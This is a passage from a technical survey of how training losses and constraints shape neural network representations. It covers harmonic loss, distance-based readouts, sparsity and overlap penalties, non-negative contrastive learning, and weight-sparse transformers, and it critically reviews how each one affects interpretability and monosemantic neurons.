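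Training after the next-token stage can change the geometry again. Li and colleagues found that, in an eight-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on example answers and training on preferences between pairs of answers both increased the effective rank. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers reduced it, and the model's outputs became less varied. The stages ran in sequence on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

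## Harmonic loss and distance-based readouts

Researchers designed most of the losses covered so far to make networks accurate, and the resulting geometry is a side effect. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (Baek, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a loss meant to make networks easier to interpret. In harmonic loss, the readout computes probabilities from distances instead of dot products.

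### From dot products to distances

A harmonic readout measures how far $h$ is from each readout vector $u_k$ and makes the probability of answer $k$ proportional to an inverse power of that distance:

$$d_k = \|h-u_k\|,\qquad p_k = \frac{d_k^{-n}}{\sum_j d_j^{-n}}$$

A softmax with logits $-n\log d_k$ gives the same probabilities, so harmonic loss is cross-entropy with a different readout. With $c$ as the correct answer, it can be written as

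$$L = \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq c}\Big(\frac{d_c}{d_j}\Big)^n\Big)$$

With a linear readout, cross-entropy depends on differences between logits. Harmonic loss depends on ratios between distances.

Suppose the class vectors form the triangle from the running example, with $u_1 = (1,0)$. As the representation of a class 1 input moves outwards along $u_1$, the two readouts give class 1 these probabilities:

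| $h$ | Distances to $u_1$, $u_2$, $u_3$ | Softmax | Harmonic, $n=1$ | Harmonic, $n=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.50, 1.32, 1.32 | 51% | 57% | 78% |
| (0.9, 0) | 0.10, 1.65, 1.65 | 66% | 89% | 99% |
| (1, 0) | 0, 1.73, 1.73 | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| (2, 0) | 1.00, 2.65, 2.65 | 91% | 57% | 78% |
| (10, 0) | 9.00, 10.54, 10.54 | over 99.9% | 37% | 41% |

The softmax probability keeps rising as $h$ gets longer. The harmonic probability reaches 100% when $h$ equals $u_1$, then falls towards one third, because a very distant point is almost equally far from all three vectors.

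Baek and colleagues suggest an exponent $n$ near $\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. Distances between random points become more alike as $D$ grows, typically differing by about $1/\sqrt D$, or 3.6% in 768 dimensions. With $n=1$, a class vector that is 3.6% closer than another gets only 3.6% more probability, but with $n=28$, about $\sqrt{768}$, it gets 2.7 times as much. The later journal version recommends basing $n$ on the data's intrinsic dimension if that is smaller than the layer's width.

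Classifying inputs by their nearest class vector goes back at least to learning vector quantization, around 1990. Work on harmonic loss is new mainly in its range of tasks and its attention to the resulting geometry.

### What the optimum determines

Baek and colleagues attribute the improved interpretability to the finite optimum. Training can stop once each representation reaches its class vector, so the vectors don't need to keep growing as they do under cross-entropy, and each class vector can serve as the centre of its class. The loss doesn't fix the vectors' lengths, because scaling all the representations and class vectors by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Weight decay could therefore shrink them all together without raising the loss.

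The optimum of the harmonic loss barely constrains angles. In the running example, any three distinct points give zero loss, including the triangle and the arrangement with a dropped feature, whose class vector is at the origin. Only the arrangement where features 2 and 3 share a direction has a positive loss, which averages 0.46 because the readout gives those two features a probability of one half each.

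Scatter within the classes makes the harmonic loss slightly lower for the triangle than for the dropped feature. If every representation lies a small distance $r$ from its class vector, $n=2$, and both arrangements have the same overall spread, the loss is about $0.67r^2$ for the triangle and $0.74r^2$ for the dropped feature. Under cross-entropy, the two losses differed by a factor of about twenty. This small difference under harmonic loss may help explain why harmonic networks can keep the shape of a task, such as a grid, instead of pushing the classes towards a simplex.

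The exponent $n$ determines which point counts as a class's centre. When a class is compact and far from the others, the loss on each input is roughly proportional to $d_c^n$, so the best class vector minimizes the sum of its distances to the class's representations, each raised to the power $n$. Suppose three of a class's four representations are at 0 on a line and the fourth is at 1. The best vector is at 0 for $n=1$, at 0.25 (the mean) for $n=2$, and at 0.49 for $n=28$. With a high exponent, the farthest example dominates the sum, as the largest error does in L4 loss.

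Baek and colleagues also offer a proof that each class vector is a weighted average of its own class's representations. The proof assumes that the repulsion from other classes cancels out. Without this assumption, the condition for a minimum also gives negative weights to representations of other classes, which can push the vector away from its own class's centre.

They list nonlinear separability as another advantage. In their example, five classes sit at $(0,0)$, $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm1)$. Harmonic loss classifies all five correctly, while cross-entropy fails on the middle one. But this is because their linear readout has no bias. With a bias of 1 for the middle class, a zero vector for it, and vectors of length 10 for the others, a linear readout gets all five right. In general, $u_i$ is closer to $h$ than $u_j$ exactly when

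$$u_i\cdot h-\tfrac12\|u_i\|^2 \;>\; u_j\cdot h-\tfrac12\|u_j\|^2$$

A harmonic readout therefore always gives the same answer as a linear readout with biases of $-\tfrac12\|u_k\|^2$, but it assigns different probabilities, so the gradients also differ.

### Five small tasks

Baek and colleagues compared the two losses on five tasks whose structure is known:

- **Lattice:** given three points on a 5×5 grid, predict the fourth corner of a parallelogram.
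- **Modular addition:** add two numbers modulo 31.
- **Equivalence classes:** decide whether two numbers below 40 leave the same remainder when divided by 5.
- **Family tree:** name the parent, grandparent or sibling of a node in a tree of 127 nodes.
- **Permutations:** combine two rearrangements of four objects.

They trained a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers, and a two-layer transformer with each loss, using 20 random seeds. The embeddings (the vectors that stand for the input tokens) had 16 dimensions, and the harmonic exponent was 1. The table gives the share of the embeddings' variance in the top two principal components, averaged over the 20 runs:

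| Task | MLP, cross-entropy | MLP, harmonic | Transformer, cross-entropy | Transformer, harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 90% | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Modular addition | 47% | 87% | 60% | 69% |
| Equivalence classes | 95% | 78% | 91% | 92% |
| Family tree | 29% | 51% | 25% | 40% |
| Permutations | 38% | 43% | 33% | 36% |

The result is clearest for the lattice, where every harmonic MLP and nearly every harmonic transformer recovered the flat grid completely. In modular addition, 14 of the 20 harmonic MLPs had all their variance in two dimensions, where the numbers form a circle. In the other six, two dimensions held 51–61% of the variance. For the family tree, only the harmonic MLP produced a recognizable tree. For permutations, harmonic loss has a higher average mainly because of a few exceptional runs. The median harmonic MLP was at 37.5%, slightly below the 38.5% for cross-entropy.

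The equivalence-class task shows a problem with the measure. The harmonic MLP scores lower than the cross-entropy MLP, even though Baek and colleagues describe its clusters as more compact and the cross-entropy clusters as elongated. Five perfectly tight clusters arranged as a simplex would score only 50%, because they spread evenly over four dimensions. Two equally large circles in perpendicular planes would also score 50% on modular addition, even though both circles would be interpretable. A high score is therefore good evidence of a clean representation only when the task's structure fits in a plane, as the lattice does.

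Harmonic networks needed either about as much training data as the others or much less, and on the lattice they generalized almost immediately. They also showed less *grokking*, where a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. Baek and colleagues measured this by comparing when training and test accuracy first stayed above 90% for 20 epochs. The comparison excludes runs that never met this threshold, so it doesn't measure how often each loss succeeds.

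Regularization could explain part of the difference. Both losses used the same weight decay and the same penalty on the embeddings, but these affect the two losses differently because only cross-entropy rewards longer vectors. In a closer look at modular addition, a cross-entropy MLP without weight decay often failed to generalize. With a strong weight decay of 0.5, it generalized only after a long delay, and its circle still left much of the variance unexplained. A harmonic MLP without weight decay generalized quickly and formed a clean circle. Strong weight decay alone therefore didn't eliminate the difference, although a fair test would tune the penalties separately for each loss.

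A missing bias could also matter. In a grid centred on the origin, several points lie on the same ray, and a linear readout without a bias has to give them all the same answer. The network would then need an additional dimension to tell them apart, which would lower its score. If the baselines had no bias, adding one would be a simple way to test this.

Baek and colleagues also changed one part of the loss at a time, using distances with an ordinary softmax or dot products with the inverse-power formula. Either change was enough to recover the lattice. For modular addition, each change improved the circle, but only both together brought the share of variance captured by two dimensions close to 100%. Varying the exponent from 1 to 10 made little difference to the lattice. Transformers sometimes formed better circles with exponents above 1.

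### Class vectors as pictures

In the most direct example of readable weights, Baek and colleagues trained a single layer to map the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit to one of ten classes. Test accuracy was nearly the same with harmonic loss (92.49%) and cross-entropy (92.50%), but the harmonic weights look like blurred digits and are almost exactly zero near the edges of the image.

This works because the model has no hidden layer, so the representation is the image itself and each class centre is also an image. In a deep network, a class centre is a point in the last hidden layer, and its coordinates still have to be interpreted. Comparing the centre with the representations of known examples can help, but one can do the same with class means from any network. Under neural collapse, the readout vectors of a cross-entropy classifier already line up with those means after centring.

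We may also learn little about the loss from the clean edges. If a border pixel is zero in every training image, its weights get no gradient under cross-entropy, so they keep their random initial values, which a little weight decay would remove.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 75.1% accuracy with harmonic loss and 74.2% with cross-entropy. The same table lists a published cross-entropy result of 77.6%, so the baseline wasn't especially strong, but the harmonic readout didn't reduce accuracy relative to it at this scale.

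### Harmonic GPT-2

Baek and colleagues trained two GPT-2 models with 128 million parameters, one with a harmonic readout and one with the standard readout, for 10,000 steps, or about 4.9 billion tokens. Both models used weight tying, and the harmonic readout used an exponent of 28. The harmonic model reached a final validation loss of 3.146, compared with 3.159 for the standard model.

The readout adds little computation, because $\|h-u_k\|^2 = \|h\|^2+\|u_k\|^2-2\,u_k\cdot h$ and the dot products take most of the computation. But the harmonic model's maximum learning rate was ten times the other model's, and its warmup was half as long. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that the learning rate partly explains the harmonic model's faster start. The learning rate could also affect the geometry, since the experiments with Coupled Adam showed that changing the optimizer can rearrange word vectors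 with hardly any change in the loss.

To measure interpretability, they tested whether related pairs of words form parallelograms. If the step from "jump" to "jumped" is the same as the step from "fasten" to "fastened", the four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram. They projected the token vectors onto the top two principal components, giving points $E$, and computed

$$\frac{\|E_{\text{jump}}-E_{\text{jumped}}-E_{\text{fasten}}+E_{\text{fastened}}\|}{\sigma}$$

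where $\sigma$ is the root-mean-square length of all the projected vectors. Over 10,000 such quadruples and twelve kinds of word pair, the harmonic model had lower errors for every kind.

This narrow test covers only two of the model's 768 dimensions and doesn't divide the error by the length of the parallelogram's sides, so four words at almost the same point get an error near zero. Something like this may happen inside the harmonic model. At layer 6, it had more parallelogram errors near zero than the standard model, but also more large ones. Uppercase and lowercase versions of a word tended to overlap in its top two components, while in the standard model they stayed apart. A low error caused by this overlap would not help anyone find a direction for capitalization.

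Small classifiers trained on the models' representations did not show a clear advantage either:

| Task and layer | F1 score, cross-entropy | F1 score, harmonic |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, layer 0 | 76.2 ± 1.5% | 77.9 ± 1.1% |
| Sentiment, layer 6 | 79.9 ± 1.3% | 79.9 ± 1.7% |
| Grammatical acceptability, layer 0 | 73.9 ± 1.0% | 74.3 ± 1.0% |
| Grammatical acceptability, layer 6 | 78.2 ± 1.7% | 77.1 ± 4.2% |

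These classifiers had a hidden layer of their own, so they don't show whether the information was easier to read along a single direction.

The class-centre interpretation is also weaker for language. In the earlier example, where a comma follows the context 75% of the time, the representation can't equal the comma's vector, since that would give the comma a probability of 100%. With $n=28$, the representation gives the right probabilities when it is only 4% closer to the comma's vector than to the other token's. Even when the next token is certain, the representation doesn't have to be very close to that token's vector for the loss to be small. If the correct vector is half as far away as each of 50,000 others, the loss is about 0.0002.

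### Other distances

*Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil et al., March 2026) replaces the Euclidean distance in harmonic loss with alternatives. Cosine distance compares only angles. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, and Bray–Curtis distance divides that sum by the total size of the coordinates. Chebyshev distance takes the largest difference. Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how the coordinates vary together.

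They tested four kinds of image network on five datasets, and language models of the GPT, BERT and Qwen types with about 110 million to 2 billion parameters. They also estimated the carbon emissions of each training run. Some of the image results show how much the outcome depends on the network:

| Network and dataset | Readout | Accuracy | Variance in top two components | Components for 90% of variance | CO₂ (grams) |
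|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 70.1% | 11% | 50 | 90 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Euclidean | 70.5% | 43% | 34 | 88 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Cosine | 73.8% | 59% | 8 | 79 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 39.9% | 10% | 50 | 3.7 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Euclidean | 28.6% | 84% | 4 | 6.4 |
| ResNet-50, Marathi sign language | Cross-entropy | 99.98% | 45% | 15.5 | 35 |
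| ResNet-50, Marathi sign language | Euclidean | 99.84% | 28% | 50 | 50 |
| ResNet-50, Marathi sign language | Cosine | 99.99% | 73% | 5.5 | 55 |

Miller-Golub and colleagues recommend cosine distance as the best all-round choice. It did well on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, but focal loss with a linear readout reached almost the same accuracy (73.5%). Across 16 combinations of dataset and network, the median advantage of cosine over Euclidean distance was less than 0.2 percentage points and not statistically significant. Several other distances did much worse.

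The experiments treat concentrated variance as a sign of better interpretability, which is risky. The Euclidean version of the vision transformer needed only four components for 90% of the variance, but its accuracy fell by eleven points. With 100 classes in roughly four dimensions, many classes have to lie close together. A perfect simplex of 100 classes would have only 2% of its variance in the top two components, so it would look like the least interpretable arrangement by this measure. The language experiments count a high effective rank as good performance and a high share of variance in the top five components as good interpretability, even though these two properties tend to oppose each other.

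In the table for the number of components, Bray–Curtis distance has a median difference of +12.8 from Euclidean distance. By the table's definition, this means Bray–Curtis needed more components, which contradicts the text's claim that it needed fewer. The sign may be reversed. None of the differences in accuracy, components or emissions was significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons.

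The energy results are mixed. The readout is a small part of a large network, so differences in energy use come mostly from training time. With a ResNet-50, cosine distance reduced emissions by 12% on CIFAR-100 but increased them by 55% on the sign-language images.

For language, Miller-Golub and colleagues report that cosine distance gave smoother training and competitive predictions in BERT and GPT, but that no readout gave a satisfactory tradeoff in Qwen. They also recommend Minkowski distance with $p=2$ as a strong alternative that often does better than Euclidean distance. The two are the same distance by definition, so any gap between them must come from the implementation or from chance, which is a reason to be cautious about the other gaps too.

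It is also unclear how closely these experiments test harmonic loss. The main text uses the inverse-power formula, but the appendix describes readouts that pass negative distances to an ordinary softmax, one of the partial versions that did worse on modular addition in Baek and colleagues' comparison. The study therefore isn't a direct replication, and no one appears to have independently repeated the GPT-2 experiment.

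### Tidy geometry and readable neurons

Baek and colleagues made more cautious claims in the journal version of December 2025. In the abstract, they now explain interpretability as "geometry of representations". They also write that the finite optimum "may be responsible" for the circles, whereas they had earlier stated that it was the cause. In a new paragraph on limitations, they say that progress in interpretability is hard to measure when no one knows what the right representation looks like, as with photographs. There they also present the link between scale invariance and better parallelograms as a conjecture, and they expect cross-entropy to do better on tasks that need a linear boundary between classes, since the vectors of a linear readout don't also have to serve as class centres.

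A perfect circle or lattice in the representations doesn't make individual neurons interpretable. Logits, Euclidean distances and cosine distances all stay the same when the representations and class vectors rotate together, so neither harmonic loss nor a loss based on cosine distance aligns features with neurons.

Manhattan, Chebyshev and Bray–Curtis distances depend on the choice of axes. For example, the point $(1,0)$ has a Manhattan distance of 1 from the origin, but after a 45° rotation the distance is 1.41. A readout based on one of these distances could therefore favour some orientations of the representation relative to the neuron axes over others. Miller-Golub and colleagues' principal-component measures can't detect such a preference, because rotation doesn't change them.

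## Penalties and constraints that separate features

Like harmonic loss, a loss computed from the logits of a linear readout can't align features with neurons. If we rotate the last hidden layer by a matrix $R$ and turn the readout to match, the logits stay the same:

$$h' = Rh,\quad U' = UR^\top \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; U'h' = UR^\top R\,h = Uh$$

$$\|h'\| = \|h\|,\qquad \|U'\|_F = \|U\|_F$$

The second line shows that penalties on the lengths of these vectors are also the same for both versions. Contrastive losses have the same symmetry. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, prove that if an objective depends only on inner products or distances between pairs of representations, every rotation of an optimal solution is also optimal. Aligning features with neurons therefore requires something that treats the neuron axes differently from other directions.

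### What breaks the symmetry

The most common example of such a constraint is an activation function that acts on each neuron separately. A network whose hidden layer is linear, $h = Wx$, can produce the rotated representation $Rh$ by using the weights $RW$. With a ReLU it usually can't. For example, rotating $h = (1,0)$ by 45° clockwise gives $(0.71,-0.71)$, and a ReLU neuron can't output a negative number.

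Penalties and constraints on individual activations also break the symmetry. The sum of the absolute activations, like Manhattan distance, depends on the choice of axes, and penalizing it favours the unrotated version. Requiring all activations to be nonnegative excludes the rotated version.

The optimizer can matter too, because Adam scales each weight's step separately. If the gradient on two weights is $(3,1)$, Adam's first step is the same size in both coordinates, so it runs along the line through $(1,1)$. If we rotate the coordinates by 45° before applying Adam and rotate the result back, the step runs along $(1,0)$ instead. Plain gradient descent takes the same step with or without the rotation.

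Breaking the symmetry makes some orientations better or easier to reach than others, but those orientations don't necessarily have a single feature on each neuron.

### Penalizing activity

The standard sparsity penalty adds the absolute values of the activations, their L1 norm, to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\sum_k |h_k|$$

An L1 penalty on activations, with coefficient $\lambda$, adds $\lambda$ to the loss for a feature of length 1 that lies along one neuron, and $\lambda\sqrt{k}$ if the feature has equal weights on $k$ neurons, so it favours features that use few neurons. A network can also reduce the penalty without separating features, by halving all its activations and doubling the readout weights. The penalty must therefore be combined with weight decay or a fixed length on the readout vectors.

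In the running example, with two neurons and a ReLU on the output, the triangle reconstructs a single active feature exactly, and so does the arrangement with one feature alone and two opposite. The triangle's average L1 norm is at least 1.24, whatever its orientation, while the other arrangement's is 1 when it lies along the neuron axes. The penalty therefore favours putting features 2 and 3 on the same neuron with opposite signs. With a third neuron, each feature can have its own, but the average L1 norm is still 1, so the penalty does not favour this over having features 2 and 3 share a neuron.

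That indifference is the starting point of Lecomte and colleagues, in *Incidental polysemanticity*. They trained Elhage and colleagues' network with one feature active at a time, no biases and an L1 penalty on the hidden layer. As long as interference from other features is negligible, the weight of feature $i$ on neuron $k$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw_{ik}}{dt} = 4\,(1-\|w_i\|^2)\,w_{ik} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(w_{ik})$$

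The reconstruction error makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all weights at the same speed. Weights above $\lambda/\big(4(1-\|w_i\|^2)\big)$ therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. With $\lambda = 0.04$ and a squared length $\|w_i\|^2$ of 0.9, this cutoff is 0.1. The cutoff rises as the squared length approaches 1, until only one neuron still represents the feature.

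Each feature usually ends up on the neuron where its weight happened to be largest at the start, and two unrelated features can end up on the same one. If their weights on that neuron have the same sign, the features interfere, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference and the neuron continues to represent both. By then, the two features' weights on other neurons are zero. They stay there because the gradient of the reconstruction error is proportional to the weight, and the L1 penalty keeps them at zero.

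With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, two given features pick the same neuron with probability $1/m$, and their signs differ half the time. Since there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, we should expect roughly

$$\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

polysemantic neurons, and the experiments agreed with this estimate. For 100 features it gives 25 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 100, and 2.5 in a layer of 1,000. Only at about 2,500 neurons does the expected number drop to one. Widening the layer until it has as many neurons as features can remove superposition, but this kind of polysemanticity persists until the number of neurons is comparable to the square of the number of features.

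A commenter objected that the result probably depends on features never being active together. Two opposite features on one neuron cancel when both are active, so training would then favor separating them. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that this was worth testing but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. They also suggested a remedy that doesn't change the loss, which is to duplicate a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and train for a few more steps. The copies might then specialize in different features.

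An L1 penalty causes a different problem when features often occur together, because it favours a single unit for their combination. If two perpendicular features of length 1 are both active, representing them with two separate neurons or latents with unit-length directions requires a total activation of 2, while a single one pointing along their sum requires only 1.41. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that such mixing in sparse autoencoders depends on how often two features are active together, whether or not they are correlated. For example, two independent features that are each active half the time are uncorrelated but are both active on a quarter of inputs. The mixing can appear in both narrow and wide autoencoders, and it results from training for low reconstruction error and few active latents at once.

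An L1 penalty is a reasonable way to concentrate features in a few neurons, but high sparsity doesn't show that those neurons are monosemantic.

### Changing the starting point instead of the loss

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) obtained single-feature neurons with ordinary squared error. They used a fixed random projection to compress 512 sparse features, about eight of them active on each input, into 64 dimensions, then trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover the features. They presented each feature alone and called a neuron monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its summed responses.

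Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one such neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that narrowly missed the threshold for counting as monosemantic. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. Although the ReLU had broken the rotation symmetry, the loss did not determine how many neurons became monosemantic.

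Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, probably because these suppress interference. If the projected features have length 1, the roughly eight active features add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.2 to a neuron that responds to a different feature. A bias of −0.4 would keep that neuron inactive on most inputs where its own feature is absent.

Jermyn and colleagues turned this observation into a training method by starting all the biases near −1. At that value no neuron responds to anything, so there is no gradient. They therefore applied weight decay to the biases, which moved them slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that it couldn't affect the final solution. The resulting networks were mostly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before.

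The best network trained with an L1 penalty on the activations was about as monosemantic as the one trained with the bias method, but had a slightly higher loss. The penalty's strength needed tuning, because a strong penalty hurt reconstruction and a weak one left more polysemantic neurons. The bias method also has a setting to tune, the decay rate, and the best value differed between tasks. When the network had to compute absolute values instead of reconstructing the features, a negative starting bias wasn't enough unless the decay was also slow.

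Even the most monosemantic networks had a group of polysemantic neurons, about as many as there were input dimensions (33 for 32 dimensions, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128). Together these neurons compute a linear function that adjusts how confident the output is. They need to respond to most features to do this, so removing them to improve a monosemanticity score would also remove a useful adjustment.

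The main drawback is that the layer must be wide. With 256 to 512 neurons, networks that started from negative biases did slightly worse than ordinary ones. They did better only with more than 512 neurons, when every feature could have its own. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation that wide layers need by deleting connections at random before training, but even modest deletion raised the loss so much that a dense layer was better for the same amount of computation. Frequent features were also a problem, and almost no monosemantic neurons remained once about 128 features, twice the number of input dimensions, were active at a time.

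Lecomte and colleagues' estimate implies that avoiding chance collisions among 512 features would take tens of thousands of neurons, but 1,024 were enough in Jermyn and colleagues' network. This could be because sharing a neuron does more harm in that network than in Lecomte and colleagues', since its neurons can't represent one feature with a positive activation and another with a negative one, and several features are active on each input. The result gives some support to the commenter's objection, but it isn't the direct test the commenter asked for.

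### Penalizing overlap

If overlap causes interference, the obvious penalty is one on the overlaps themselves:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2$$

For $n$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, this sum is at least $n(n-m)/m$, by the argument behind the Welch bound. With more features than dimensions, the sum can be zero only if some directions have length zero. In the running example, the sum is 1.5 for the triangle, 2 for the shared direction and 0 for the dropped feature. Squared error with a linear readout and no bias is the same for all three arrangements, so even a tiny penalty makes the network drop a feature.

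With cross-entropy, it takes a larger $\lambda$ to make dropping a feature worthwhile, because the triangle has a much lower loss. When the vectors are long enough to give each stored feature a logit of 3, the triangle has an average loss of 0.02 and a penalty sum of 13.5, while dropping a feature gives a loss of 0.43 and a penalty sum of 0. Dropping the feature therefore gives the lower total once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.03. The resulting network may look easy to interpret because its feature directions are perpendicular, but it doesn't represent feature 3 at all.

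Fixing all the directions at length 1 prevents the network from dropping features, but the network can still merge them. Suppose four features have to fit into two dimensions. The squared overlaps sum to 4 whether the directions are spaced 45° apart or two features share each axis and become indistinguishable. Raising the overlaps to the fourth power instead breaks this tie, much as L4 loss breaks the tie under squared error. The sum is then 2 for the spread-out directions and 4 for the merged ones.

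Penalties of this kind also require knowing the feature directions, which are usually unknown in a trained network. Researchers therefore penalize correlations between neurons instead, as in the decorrelation losses for self-supervised learning. Those losses do not align features with neurons or limit superposition. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) treats decorrelation as a way to get monosemantic neurons. But it also describes polysemantic neurons as fitting $n$ concepts into fewer than $n$ dimensions, which confuses polysemanticity with superposition.

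### Forbidding negative activations

Non-negative contrastive learning keeps the contrastive loss and adds a ReLU to the representation that the loss compares:

$$f_+(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(f(x))$$

In ordinary contrastive training, two unrelated images can share active coordinates and still have an inner product of zero, because positive and negative products cancel. If coordinates can't be negative, the inner product is zero only when the images share no active coordinates, so pushing unrelated images apart makes the representation sparse. The constraint also ties the features to the axes. Representations at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ can swap places, but rotating them gives at least one a negative coordinate.

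Wang and colleagues make this precise for a variant called the spectral contrastive loss. Minimizing it amounts to factorizing a table of how often two augmented images come from the same original. With the sign constraint it becomes non-negative matrix factorization, a classical method known for splitting data into recognizable parts, such as the parts of a face. They assume that the data consist of hidden classes, that the two views in a positive pair are independent once their class is known, and that the representation has exactly one coordinate per class. Then an optimal representation is

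$$\phi_j(x) = \frac{P(c_j\mid x)}{\sqrt{P(c_j)}}$$

Coordinate $j$ is the probability that the input belongs to class $j$, rescaled by how common the class is. If every class also has at least one example that belongs to no other class, this is the only solution, apart from reordering and rescaling the coordinates. The assumption about positive pairs is as doubtful here as in other theories of contrastive learning. Wang and colleagues respond that the hidden classes can be very narrow, such as one model of car, but the representation then needs correspondingly more coordinates.

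A nonnegativity constraint separates features if the layer is wide enough, but can merge them if it isn't. In the running example, the triangle had an InfoNCE loss of 0.09 at a temperature of 0.5. Nonnegative vectors can't be more than 90° apart, so they can't form the triangle, whose vectors are 120° apart. The lowest loss in two dimensions is then 0.59, which comes from merging two features. Spreading the features at 0°, 45° and 90° gives 0.60. With a third dimension, each feature can have its own neuron, and the loss falls to 0.24.

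In experiments on small images, about 90% of the coordinates were zero for any given image, compared with almost none under ordinary contrastive training. Some coordinates were zero for every image, 86 out of 512 in one case. Wang and colleagues made some of these active again by computing the gradient as if the ReLU were a GELU, which passes a gradient for negative inputs. This helped on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but did worse than the plain ReLU on ImageNet-100.

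A 2026 successor tries to go further. Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*, point out that a bird and a plane may both appear against a blue sky. Two views of the bird should agree on the "sky" coordinate, but the bird and the plane are a negative pair, so the loss also pushes that coordinate down. Their method, BayesNCL, adds a small network that outputs a probability $\alpha_k$ for each coordinate and sets the coordinate to zero if $\alpha_k$ is at most 0.5. With $m$ as the resulting mask of zeros and ones, the loss is

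$$L = L_{\text{InfoNCE}}(z\odot m) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(m\mid x)\,\|\,p(m)\big)$$

where the second term penalizes gates that are open more often than a sparse target $p(m)$ allows. On ImageNet-100, the three methods compare as follows. Class consistency is the share of the images activating a coordinate that belong to its most frequent class, and the retrieval test uses 256 selected coordinates to find images of the same class.

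| Method | Class consistency | Accuracy of a linear readout | Precision of the top five retrieved images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive learning | 1.0% | 68.3% | – |
| Non-negative contrastive learning | 14.9% | 69.6% | 12.6% |
| BayesNCL | 36.1% | 70.4% | 13.1% |

Neither constraint reduced accuracy, which is the most useful finding for anyone considering them. The consistency scores are harder to interpret. Ordinary contrastive training scores 1%, the chance level for 100 classes, because nearly every image activates every coordinate at least slightly. It would get the same score even if each coordinate's largest values came from a single class. A neuron that detected sky perfectly would also score badly because it would respond to many classes. If it responded equally to 20 classes, its consistency would be 5%.

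BayesNCL more than doubles the consistency of non-negative contrastive learning, but raises retrieval precision by only half a point. Part of the gain in consistency may come from removing features that classes share, which would make the method worse for finding those features. Only half of the coordinates were in use on ImageNet-100. The result also depends on how training samples the gates. With another common sampling method, consistency was 11.7%, lower than without gates.

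Cui and colleagues offer direct evidence for the conflict over shared features. Under non-negative contrastive learning on CIFAR-100, coordinates that were active more often had more variable gradients, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.82 during training. With the gates, the correlation was lower at nearly every stage but fluctuated between −0.07 and 0.64. Some of this correlation would appear even without conflict, because a coordinate that is rarely active also rarely receives a gradient.

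### Removing connections

Sparse weights can also break the rotation symmetry. A 2×2 identity matrix has two nonzero entries, but after a 45° rotation it has four. A limit on nonzero weights therefore favors orientations that need far fewer of them. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025) applies this idea to small language models. The training loss is ordinary next-token cross-entropy, but after each step the procedure sets all but the largest weights to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

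At a similar loss, the sparsely connected models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. A circuit is the set of neurons and connections that carries out a particular task, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A neuron with few inputs and outputs is easier to trace, whether or not it has a single meaning. An important difference from Jermyn and colleagues' failed attempt, which used random connections, is that training determines which connections remain. The models still need far more computation than dense ones of the same ability, and the problem of keeping them interpretable at larger sizes remains unsolved.

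### How much needs separating?

These methods rest on the assumptions that networks mix unrelated concepts enough to make separating them worthwhile, and that separating them does no harm. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) disputes the second assumption. It proposes that large models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons, and it introduces a way to identify and inhibit such neurons during training. The non-negative contrastive results are evidence that this hypothesis about scale doesn't hold everywhere, though the networks in those experiments were much smaller than modern language models.

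Findings from late 2026 cast doubt on the first assumption. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one language model have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He also returned to InceptionV1, the image model that supplied much of the early evidence for polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after architectural changes that help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one type, but didn't combine unrelated ones. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, but if it holds more widely, better architectures could achieve much of what these penalties are for.

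Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one concept. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", which begins the name of the software, John the Ripper, and is also the name of the evangelist. A training penalty that stopped the neuron from responding to unrelated inputs would split a coherent function in two. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises the possibility that the inputs that seem to give a neuron several concepts may share a word with several senses. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and about money could be detecting the word itself.

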